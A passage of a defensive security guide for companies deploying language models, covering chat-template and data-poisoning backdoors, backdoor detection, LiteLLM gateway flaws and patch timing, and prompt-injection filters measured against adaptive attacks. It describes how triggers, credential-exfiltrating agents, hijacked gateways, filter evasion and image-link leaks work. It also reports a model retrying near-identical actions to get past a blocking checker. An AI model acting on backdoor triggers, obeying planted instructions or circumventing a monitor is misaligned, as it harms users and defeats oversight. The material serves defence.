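Chat templates are harder to avoid. A chat template is a small program that arranges the operator's instructions and the user's messages in the layout a model expects, and it runs on every request. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to such templates to make them insert hidden instructions when the user's message contained a chosen phrase. Across 18 models,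 the phrase cut average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%, and without it the models behaved normally. The altered files passed Hugging Face's scans. A filter on incoming messages would not have caught the hidden instructions either, because they were in the template.

Unlike weights, a template is readable text, so the company can compare it line by line with the original developer's version. Fogel and colleagues object that this would flag every legitimate customisation, which matters to a platform with thousands of customised models but hardly to a company that admits one or two a year. Platforms could also have people read the templates, since Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct ones in April 2026.

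Configuration files need the same comparison because they can direct the loading software to another file, which may be a pickle, or list extra packages to install. The previous section's rules for admitting packages apply to any packages they list.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker alters training data to change what a model learns. This can create a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An attacker with a backdoor in the sorting model could put the trigger in a fraudulent invoice to have it marked urgent. If the trigger were a subject rather than a phrase, the model could give every security warning the lowest priority.

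*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

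With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

The team chose gibberish because it can be measured without further training. A model that secretly forwards mail would be much more harmful, and the figure of 250 should not be assumed to hold for more complicated behaviour or much larger models. Smaller experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data for other behaviours too. The team found this when it taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and when it fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further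 on a smaller dataset) to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data.

Later work has produced more dangerous behaviour, but it assumes the attacker controls the fine-tuning. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment that trained agents to work normally until the date reached a chosen year. After that, on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, the agents added a second tool call that sent credentials to the attacker. Their visible answers never mentioned it. Standard safety benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, but monitoring the tool calls did.

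The sorting model is exposed to both kinds of attacker. Its author could have deliberately trained a backdoor into it, or trained it on a public collection of emails that somebody else had poisoned.

### What backdoor detection can do

From 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI on detecting backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but much less reliable on large models than on small ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the harmful behaviour. It was arguably more successful but takes far more computing. The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, and says nobody can yet remove a backdoor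 and be certain that none of it remains. Models also pick up accidental triggers from patterns in their training data, so finding a real trigger does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

The best published result for language models is better than this assessment suggests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research on a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The scanner prompts a model to produce text freely, because the model may repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, and looks for a trigger among them. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

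That is a miss rate of 12%, but 13 clean models are too few to establish the false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13. The false-alarm rate matters because backdoors are presumably rare. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged only 1% of clean models, about one alarm in 12 would be genuine.

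The scanner also depends on the model repeating its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was a topic, an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that backdoor research has been moving toward such triggers because ordinary subject matter doesn't stand out the way odd words do.

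A newer method suits the sorting model especially well because the company knows which open model the stranger started from. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and ranks tokens by how strongly the difference responds to them, relative to a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same original model. This doesn't require running the suspect model. The highest-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but these were in small models with a simple artificial task. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models to suppress this measurement, the method failed on all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

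A company can also search for backdoor triggers using only a model's outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a program that repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as new questions. The program found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds and raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. If the rounds were independent, 100 of them would find about 89% of backdoors and wrongly flag about 16% of clean models. They probably aren't independent, because detection rates varied between models and both false alarms came from the same model.

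None of these methods can certify that a model is clean. Khilar also cites mathematical proofs that, for some types of neural network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Those proofs do not cover every backdoor installed by ordinary fine-tuning, so detection is still worth attempting.

### Signed weights and hashed datasets

A publisher can sign a model much as it would a software package, by hashing each file and signing the list of hashes. The list should include the chat template, configuration and scripts, because a signature on the weights alone stays valid even if an attacker replaces any of these.

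A valid signature shows that the weights haven't changed since the publisher signed them, but not what the model learned, so a model trained on poisoned data can still have one. The developer's signature also can't be used to verify converted files. Most GGUF files come from volunteers who compress a developer's original model, and compression changes the hashes, so the signature no longer matches. The company can avoid this by downloading the signed original and compressing it itself.

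A dataset's hash proves less than a signature because it shows that the company's copy matches the one that was hashed, but not who computed the hash. Anyone who can replace a dataset on a website can usually replace the hash beside it. NCSC-NZ and its partners add that such checks do not cover changes made before publication. An attacker who plants 250 documents on public websites in May can therefore poison a dataset that its publisher collects and hashes in June, and every later check will succeed.

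Dataset hashes are still worth recording. If someone discovers next year that a public email collection was poisoned, a record linking each model to the hashes of its training data will show the company which models to withdraw.

The agencies advise organisations to keep outside data on an isolated system until they have tested it. This advice would apply if the company replaced the stranger's model with one fine-tuned on its own mail, because outsiders wrote much of that mail. An attacker could send a few hundred messages in the hope that they entered the training data. This would be harder if staff assigned the urgency labels, because the attacker would then control only the text.

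### Admitting the sorting model

The company can now put these checks in order. Each step leaves a gap that another has to cover.

| Step | What the company does | What it cannot catch | What must cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Checks who uploaded the model and which original it came from | A hijacked account; an honest author with poisoned data | Scan, isolated loading, behavioural tests |
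| Format | Accepts only safetensors; refuses custom scripts; compares the template and configuration with the originals | Behaviour in the weights; bugs in the inference server | Behavioural tests; restricted deployment and server patches |
| Hash | Records a hash of every file and loads only its own stored copy | Anything wrong before the first download | All the later steps |
| Scan | Runs two scanners that use different methods | New ways of hiding code; behaviour in the weights | Isolated loading; behavioural tests |
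| Isolated loading | Loads the model on a disposable machine without credentials or internet access, and logs what it does | Code that stays inactive during the test | Firewall around the inference server |
| Behavioural tests | Compares the model's labels with those of staff on several hundred real emails | A trigger that none of the emails contains | Restricted deployment; monitoring of labels |
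| Restricted deployment | Blocks outgoing connections; gives the server no credentials; accepts only three possible labels | A wrong label | Staff who can still see every message; alarms and recovery |

If the model passes the format check, the scan and isolated loading should find little, because safetensors leaves almost no room for hidden code. These two steps matter much more if the only available copy is a pickle file. The company can then convert it to safetensors on the disposable machine, keep the new file and erase the machine. It should not rely on a test that finds nothing, since Pradhan and colleagues found that code designed to stay inactive on virtual machines was the hardest to detect.

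In the behavioural tests, asking what an attacker would gain is a better way to look for triggers than testing a large random sample of mail. The testers can take an invoice, a password reset and a security warning, change one detail at a time, such as the sender or the date, and see whether the label changes without good reason. Khilar's method would take little effort to add if the model is small enough. A clean result would rule out a careless attacker, but not one who knew about the method.

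The last step protects the company most. The sorting model only needs to return "urgent", "normal" or "low", so a few lines of ordinary code can reject anything else. Even an undetected backdoor can then only put messages in the wrong order. The company can reduce that harm with a fixed rule that marks mail from its bank and its security suppliers as urgent, whatever the model returns.

### When the buyer never sees the weights

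The company cannot apply most of this procedure to the assistant's hosted model, because it never receives the model file. For the same reason, malicious code in the file cannot run on the company's servers. The provider bears that risk instead, and should be able to explain how it checks outside models and training data and whether independent testers have looked for backdoors.

The company can still test behaviour, and should do so through the finished assistant. Matsuoka argues that tests in a chat window cannot certify how the same model will act with different tools, stored memories and instructions, since any of these could contain the trigger. The test assistant should use made-up mail and a mail tool that records messages without sending them. The company can also set the date in its test prompts a year or two ahead, which would expose a simple date trigger like SilentCall's if the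 trigger year fell in that range. It has to repeat these tests for each new version of the model.

Backdoor tests do not address privacy, which is a simpler problem. As Matsuoka points out, a hosted provider can keep the prompts it receives without any backdoor, whereas a model on an isolated server cannot send anything out, even if it was trained to do so. The company does not know the sorting model's author, but a firewall can keep the mail that model processes inside the company. Every prompt to the hosted model goes outside, even though the provider is a known business with a contract. The company therefore has to decide which mail and documents the hosted model may receive, and enforce that choice before the text reaches the gateway.

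## Running gateways and inference servers that still have serious bugs

The text that the company allows out passes through its LiteLLM gateway. Pinning and provenance checks can show that its copy of LiteLLM is genuine, but genuine copies had about ten serious flaws in 2026. For part of the year, the company will be running a gateway that somebody knows how to break into, so it has to arrange the network, the keys and the server to leave an intruder with little to gain.

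### What an attacker gets from a gateway

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what an intruder can read, including every provider key, the database password, and all prompts and answers. Provider keys in a configuration file are in plain text. Those in the gateway's database are encrypted, but the server also holds their decryption key. Clark's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) compares the theft of such a database to the loss of a cloud account, because one record often contains an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit or an Anthropic key with administrator rights.

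Gateway logs can contain credentials that nobody meant to store. Help Net Security reported in October that LiteLLM had seen Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, include a user's GitHub token in text passing through the gateway. A gateway that logs full answers would keep a copy of the token.

An intruder who controls a gateway can also change the model's answers. Obsidian's researchers routed Claude Code through a gateway they had taken over and inserted a request to run a command, and Claude Code ran it on the developer's computer. A classifier was supposed to approve each action, but its input came through the same gateway, so the researchers altered that input too. If the company buys the vendor's checker, the checker should therefore connect to its own model by a route that avoids the gateway.

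The company's inference server, vLLM, is a less valuable target because it holds no keys, though it does read all incoming mail.

In February 2026 the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*. The default administrator key worked on 294 of them, including 191 that required no key at all. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes attackers trying to extract keys from gateways that accept the default key or require none.

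### LiteLLM's flaws in 2026

| Flaw | What an attacker needed | What the attacker gained | Repaired in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in the key check (CVE-2026-42208) | A connection to the gateway | The contents of its database | 1.83.7 |
| Command injection in tool-connection tests (CVE-2026-42271) | Any user's key | The ability to run commands on the server | 1.83.7 |
| Chain of three flaws (CVE-2026-47101, 47102 and 40217) | An ordinary user's key | Administrator rights, then commands on the server | 1.83.14 |
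| Redirected requests (CVE-2026-59823) | Any user's key | Provider keys | 1.83.9 |
| Login bypass (CVE-2026-48710) | A connection to a gateway with no checking proxy in front | Management pages | 1.84.0 |

The SQL injection vulnerability was in the code that checks callers' keys, so an attacker could exploit it without a valid key. The gateway inserted whatever the caller supplied as a key directly into a database command. LiteLLM fixed this with a parameterised query. David C says there is no equivalent fix for prompt injection.

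The command injection was in two pages that let users test a connection to an MCP server before saving it. The gateway starts some MCP servers on its own machine with a command, and these pages ran whatever command the user supplied. They checked that the user had a key but not that the user was an administrator. CISA confirmed on 8 June that attackers were using the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026).

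Researchers at Horizon3.ai found that attackers did not need the key if they combined this flaw with the login bypass in the table's last row. The bypass came from Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM uses. Attackers could exploit it by sending a false Host header, the part of a web request that names the server. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, most gateways were safe because a proxy or similar service in front of them already checked the header. This outer layer protected the gateways from an attack that its owners did not know about.

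Obsidian's chain began on the page where ordinary users create their own keys. LiteLLM checked whom a new key was for but not which pages it could open, so a user could create one that opened the administrators' pages. The user could then change their role to administrator on the page for editing their own record. The last step used the custom filter feature, which lets administrators upload Python code to inspect prompts and answers. This code was supposed to run in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine, but it could escape. According to DepScope, a catalogue of software bugs, the code ran as root, the account with full privileges, in LiteLLM's default container.

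Obsidian attributes the whole chain to code that relied on an earlier check. The page for editing users relied on a check of who could open it, and that check relied on permissions that users had written themselves. Obsidian reported the flaws on 19 February. LiteLLM fixed part of the filter feature within five days, but the full fix took about two months because several other pages lacked the same check.

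*Race Against The Patch* describes four ways of taking over a LiteLLM server, each built for a different version released between March and early May. The security company STAR Labs developed them while preparing for the Pwn2Own hacking contest. As LiteLLM fixed the flaws, the team found new ones, usually within two weeks. Most were minor by themselves. The version used at the contest lacked a fix that LiteLLM's developers had already made to their main code, so even a recent stable release may not contain every known fix.

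Few of these mistakes are specific to AI. The security company Check Point says in ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* that two of the flaws belong to well-understood classes of error. One was the redirection flaw, which let any user make the gateway send provider keys to a server they chose. LiteLLM hired outside auditors after the March attack and now pays up to $3,000 for reports of the worst flaws. This scrutiny may partly explain why the list of flaws is so long, so a gateway with fewer published flaws is not necessarily safer.

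### Similar failures in other tools

In 2025 researchers at GitGuardian found a flaw in Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers. Customers could choose the folder Smithery used to build their server, and Smithery did not check that the folder was theirs. The researchers chose another folder and obtained a token that controlled more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers. The token's excessive privileges made a small mistake in checking folders much more serious. Smithery fixed the flaw and replaced the token within two days, and nobody has found evidence of abuse, according to SC Media's *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* (2025).

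Obsidian also found a way to run commands through Flowise, a tool for assembling AI workflows from ready-made blocks, again using an MCP server that runs on the same machine. In *17 posts tagged with "security"*, LiteLLM traces one of its own command injections to Anthropic's MCP development kit, which starts any program it is told to start. LiteLLM now lets only administrators start programs, and only from a permitted list, but some programs on that list can run arbitrary code. Anyone with a LiteLLM administrator's key should therefore count as having control of the server.

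Self-hosted models have the added problem that their owners rarely update them, as Xu and colleagues found with Ollama.

### The arithmetic of patching

Clark's team at the security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit LiteLLM's SQL flaw on 26 April 2026. The flaw had appeared 36 hours and seven minutes earlier in GitHub's global advisory database, which supplies many automatic alerts. The attacker went straight to the three LiteLLM database tables that hold keys and settings, and knew the exact spelling of their names. Clark saw no sign that the attempt produced a usable key.

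Suppose a company installs updates at fixed intervals, and the alert arrives at a random moment between two of them. The table shows how often the next update would come more than 36 hours after the alert.

| Update interval | Chance of updating too late | Average exposure after hour 36 | Longest exposure after hour 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0% | None | None |
| 3 days | 50% | 9 hours | 1.5 days |
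| 7 days | 79% | 2.2 days | 5.5 days |
| 30 days | 95% | 13.5 days | 28.5 days |

The averages include cases where the update arrives in time. The company with the assistant replaces its gateway image monthly, so it is in the bottom row.

One flaw is a small sample, and a first recorded attack does not mean that every gateway is attacked at the same time. Clark notes that attackers exploited a recent flaw in marimo, a programming notebook, more quickly. But CISA warned about the command injection about seven weeks after the fixed version was released, so an update that comes too late for the first attacks can still prevent later ones.

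The company can gain time by watching LiteLLM's GitHub page for warnings. LiteLLM published its notice about the SQL flaw there on 20 April, more than five days before the first recorded attack. With a weekly update cycle, starting from that notice reduces the chance of updating too late from 79% to 24%. CISA's list of exploited flaws would have been far too slow, since *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reported the addition on 11 May, about two weeks after the attack.

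US policy has also moved towards faster repairs for the worst flaws. In a directive to federal agencies on 10 June, CISA (2026) ranked flaws by four criteria: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets all four, agencies must repair it within three days and check for signs of a break-in, according to CyberScoop. Attackers needed only half that time for LiteLLM, which is a good reason to check as well as repair.

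### What has to hold until the patch arrives

The most valuable layer is a gateway that does not accept connections from the internet. Suppose, using invented rates, that after hour 36 a public gateway has a 1% chance per day of a successful attack, and a private one, which only the company's application can reach, has a 0.02% chance. With monthly updates, the total risk from one severe flaw is about 12% for the public gateway and 0.3% for the private one. With weekly updates, the public gateway's risk is still about 2%. Keeping the gateway private would remain the better choice even if its daily rate were several times higher.

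A private address is not enough if every laptop and server in the company can use it. Network segmentation divides the network into zones with firewall rules between them, so an attacker who controls the mail connector, for example, cannot connect to the gateway. Outgoing connections need rules too. If the gateway can contact only its two model providers, its database and the log server, the redirection flaw cannot send keys to an attacker's machine. An intruder with full control of the gateway could still send data out through their own account at one of the permitted providers.

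If each project has its own provider key, the company can revoke one key without stopping the other projects, and can see from the provider's bill which key a thief is using. But if one gateway stores all the keys, an intruder can steal them together. To limit what one break-in exposes, the company has to run a separate gateway and database for the assistant, which adds a server to patch. Each key should also have the narrowest rights the provider offers, since a gateway that only requests answers doesn't need to manage the company's account.

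The provider should enforce spending caps, because a thief can use a stolen key without going through the gateway, and an intruder in the gateway can change any limits set there. If the assistant normally costs $80 a day and the provider enforces a limit of $200 a day, a thief who has the key for three days can cost the company at most $600. With a limit of $20,000 a month, the thief could spend the full amount in the same three days. A tight cap lets the thief stop the assistant by using up its allowance, and no cap keeps the prompts confidential.

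Running the gateway's container under an unprivileged account makes it harder for an intruder to install software, alter the gateway's program or break out to the host machine, but it doesn't protect the secrets the gateway uses. Wiz has seen attackers search LiteLLM's running process for its master key, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. After a break-in, the company has to replace every credential the gateway could read, even if the container kept the intruder off the rest of the machine.

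### Should paying attention to private customers come first?

LiteLLM releases fixes for the most severe bugs to users of its private registry first, arguing that a public patch is a "blueprint" for attackers with AI agents.

STAR Labs read the LiteLLM gateway's fixes as they appeared and, while using Claude Opus 4.6 to examine one, found a gap that it used in its next two attacks. The model also found a way to overload the gateway's database within minutes. People still had to work out how to combine the flaws, though newer models may need less help. In its June notice, CISA also warns that AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack.

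The same work also provides the best argument for open-source users. X41, Obsidian and STAR Labs each found a way to run forbidden code through the custom filter feature, and Obsidian and STAR Labs also found that users could make themselves administrators. If three research teams can find similar flaws within weeks, attackers may find them before any patch is public. They would then be attacking open-source users during the private period through a flaw that LiteLLM could already fix, and those users would have had no warning to switch off the feature. When the patch came out, open-source users would face the same race as before.

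Private repairs may also stay secret for less time than LiteLLM hopes, because anyone who receives the new version can compare it with the old one. Outsiders sometimes catch omissions in a repair. In April, LiteLLM stopped users from inserting references to the server's secrets in live requests, but overlooked the same references in saved settings. STAR Labs noticed and used the saved settings to obtain the master key. Fewer people could notice such an omission in a private repair.

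The disagreement depends largely on how often someone else discovers the flaw during the private period. Suppose there are 1,000 gateways, 200 of them with private access, and attackers break into 10% of those that get the patch only when it is public. Publishing to everyone at once leads to 100 break-ins. Releasing privately first protects the 200 and reduces the total to 80. But if attackers who discover the flaw during the private period break into 240 more of the open-source gateways, private release reduces expected break-ins only when the chance of discovery is below one in 12. LiteLLM has published no estimate of that chance, and the overlap between the three teams suggests that it is not negligible.

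LiteLLM could reduce the unfairness by keeping the private period to a few days and ending it as soon as anyone reports an attack. It could also announce in advance the hour it will publish a patch for a severe bug, without giving details, so that open-source users have someone ready to install it. Sometimes it could recommend a general protection immediately. For example, using a proxy that checks the Host header is ordinary good practice, and recommending one would have revealed little about the login bypass.

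Private access is worth having for the company if the terms are reasonable, because otherwise it would have to wait. It would still need the other layers of defence against flaws that LiteLLM's maintainers don't yet know about.

### Deploying the assistant's gateway

1. Search the company's servers and cloud accounts for other gateways. Clark warns that development teams often set them up without a security review. Remove the unnecessary ones and give the rest an owner.

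2. Create a gateway and database for the assistant alone. Start from a current release that has passed the admission checks. Releasebot listed a development build of version 1.114.0 on 4 December, so the April versions in the table of flaws are long out of date.

3. Replace the default master key with a long random one before connecting the gateway to any network. Keep this key and the one that decrypts the provider keys in a separate secrets store, out of the gateway's database.

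4. Turn off what the assistant doesn't use, including custom filter code, MCP connections and key creation by ordinary users. The application already holds the tokens for mail and documents, and they should stay there. Also turn off the option to keep accepting requests when the database is unavailable. In version 1.82.3 that option could give a stranger administrator rights.

5. Put a proxy in front that accepts only the correct host name and the one or two addresses the application needs for model requests. Allow connections to the proxy only from the application, and to the management pages only from one administrator's machine.

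6. Block all outgoing connections except those to the two providers, the database and the log server.

7. Run the container under an unprivileged account with a read-only file system and no cloud credentials. Leave full prompts and answers out of the logs unless someone has a specific need for them.

8. Create a new key at each provider for the assistant alone, without administrator rights, and set a daily spending cap there. Give the application its own gateway key, limited to the models it uses.

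9. Subscribe a shared mailbox to the security notices on LiteLLM's GitHub page, and name two people who can start the emergency update procedure. Aim to install severe repairs within 24 hours. If that isn't possible, block the affected feature at the proxy or shut the gateway down.

10. Test the result before connecting any real mail. Try to reach the gateway from the internet and from an ordinary laptop, try the default key, and try to contact an unknown address from inside the container. All four attempts should fail. Repeat them after every update, because a new version can change a default.

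vLLM needs a shorter version of the same procedure. It should accept requests only from the application, run under an unprivileged account and have no route to the internet or the rest of the network.

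## Filtering what enters and leaves the model

Even a well-protected gateway delivers a stranger's email to the hosted model, along with any instructions hidden in it. The company can put five safeguards between the mailbox and the finished answer. The first four are probabilistic controls, while the fifth, which removes links and images from the answer, is mostly ordinary code.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested several of these safeguards in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplace tasks for agents with tools such as email. Without any safeguard, an agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the tasks, a baseline for measuring how much each safeguard reduces task completion.

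### From the mailbox to the answer

The application first marks the email as outside text by putting a special sequence of characters around it and telling the model to treat everything inside as data. The sequence should be random and new for each request so that an attacker can't imitate it. A related method repeats the user's request after the email. Both add a few dozen tokens and almost no delay, and Gemini completed about as many AgentDojo tasks with them as without. But marking cut the tasks completed by the open model Llama 3.3 from 57% to 39%. Baracaldo calls such written rules "Pretty Please" enforcement, because nothing outside the model makes it comply.

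An input classifier then scores the email for signs of planted instructions. It is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. If the score passes a threshold, the application withholds the email or cuts out the suspicious part. Documents and tool results need the same check because they also enter the prompt. The check has to finish before the main model starts, so it delays every step of a task, though a small classifier should need much less time than the main model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe how attackers can change the alphabet, spacing or language of a phrase to get it past a filter. The application should therefore convert unusual characters to a standard form before scoring the text.

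Input classifiers miss planted instructions that look like routine office requests. "Please send the latest price list to this address" could come from a customer or a thief, and the classifier often has no information about what the user asked for. Many of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues collected had no obviously hostile wording. Classifiers can also block a lot of legitimate work. Two of the four classifiers in their tests, from Protect AI and PIGuard, cut Gemini's completed tasks from 74% to 39%. A third, PromptGuard, left the figure at 72% but stopped very few attacks.

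If the email gets through, the next safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to train the model to resist planted instructions while still completing the user's task. This training adds no delay when the model is in use, but the company can't adjust it, and it may not work against attacks unlike those used in training. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to it, 96% succeeded. They point out that in image recognition, this kind of training gave real protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI's method appears closer to that approach.

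The model's output then goes through another check. Fixed patterns can find card numbers, which have a known format, but looking for trade secrets takes a classifier. For tool requests, a second model can check whether the action is dangerous, as the vendor's checker would for the assistant. These checks delay every answer to staff and every tool call. The checker is likely to miss a harmful action that looks normal, such as an email to a new customer. Giving it the whole conversation would help it detect such actions, but would also expose it to the attacker's text.

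A model may also try to get around a refusal. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs after a second model had blocked an action, mostly by requesting something very similar, while GPT-6 Astra never did. To be safe, the application should end the task after one or two refusals.

The last safeguard removes links and images from the answer. Many programs fetch an image as soon as they display a message, and the image's web address can contain text. A manipulated model could therefore put a line from a confidential document into an image address on the attacker's server, and the program would send it there when the user opened the answer. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot worked this way. Links are somewhat less dangerous because someone usually has to click them.

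Ordinary code can delete every image and link except those that point to a short list of approved sites, with almost no delay. Staff lose some useful links, so the company would probably add its own document store to the list. The same code should also filter the emails the assistant sends. It can't stop data from leaking through an approved site that outsiders can also use, or in the plain text of an email to the attacker.

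### What happens when the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences. Three used special prompts, three used training, four were classifiers and two relied on a test meant to be hidden from the attacker. Some were designed against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

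Their main attack on agents was a search program. A language model proposed a planted instruction, the program tried it on the protected agent, and the language model used the result to write a better one, for up to 800 tries. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "fixed attack" is a standard attack included in AgentDojo.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries before first success |
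|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Marking (Spotlighting) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor classifier | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

MELON, one of the two hidden tests, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs produce the same tool call, the instruction for that call probably came from the email. The second run roughly doubles the number of model calls.

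PIGuard and MELON look perfect on the fixed attack alone, but Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why such tests overstate protection. First, public collections of attacks are small, and developers often build their defences using similar examples, so a good score may only show that a defence recognises attacks like those used to build it. Second, a fixed test covers only existing attacks, while real attackers also write new ones. The researchers found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

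People did even better than the program. More than 500 entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the program and the participants had attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, the best individual in 75%, and the participants together in all 29.

These attackers got more feedback than a stranger emailing the company would. The program received each classifier's score, and the competitors could watch the agent work, whereas someone who emails the assistant usually sees nothing unless the attack succeeds. So the table doesn't mean that 90% of malicious emails would get past a filter. But an attacker can download an open classifier such as PromptGuard, connect it to the same commercial model and practise in private before sending anything.

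### How well current models resist

The models in those tests are now old. Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions, has since built a harder benchmark with the British and American government AI institutes. It contains about 1,800 attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, both from early September, report results on the benchmark alongside other tests.

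| Model and test | Attempts | Safeguards against injection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Off | 0.1% |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Off | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Unclear | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | 1 | Not stated | 0.21% |
| Fable 5.1, adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | Off | 57% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios |
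| Fable 5.1, adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | On | 13% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, adaptive attacks on computer use | 200 per scenario | On or off | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, web browsing | 10 per scenario | Off | 2.6% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, web browsing | 10 per scenario | On | None |

Newer versions of all three model families have come out since, so a buyer should ask for the same figures for the version it will use.

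The Gray Swan results suggest that Fable resists these attacks better than the others, but the comparison is rough. The models had different safeguards and faced slightly different sets of attacks. Competitors also tailor attacks to the models they are given, which makes other models look stronger.

The adaptive tests matter more than the fixed benchmark. In the benchmark's coding scenarios, only 0.3% of attacks on Fable succeeded within 15 attempts. But when Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each, it succeeded in 38 of them. Anthropic calls this test deliberately generous to the attacker, which had practised on the same scenarios. The result is still a reason not to choose a model by its score on a fixed benchmark.

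All the successful attacks in that coding test were on an older model, Opus 4.8, which received the requests because of another filter. Fable has a classifier that diverts requests to Opus 4.8 if they seem related to hacking. It diverted about 64% of the requests in the test, and none of the 2,826 that Fable answered itself led to a successful attack. This comparison probably overstates Fable's resistance, since the classifier may have diverted the most aggressive attacks, but a filter against one kind of misuse clearly sent many requests to a model with weaker protection against another. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2, so the weakness should matter less often, although blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

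The browsing result also calls for caution because the testers wrote the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to Fable. Even if the true success rate were 2.7% of scenarios, a test of 110 scenarios would have about a 5% chance of finding no successful attacks.

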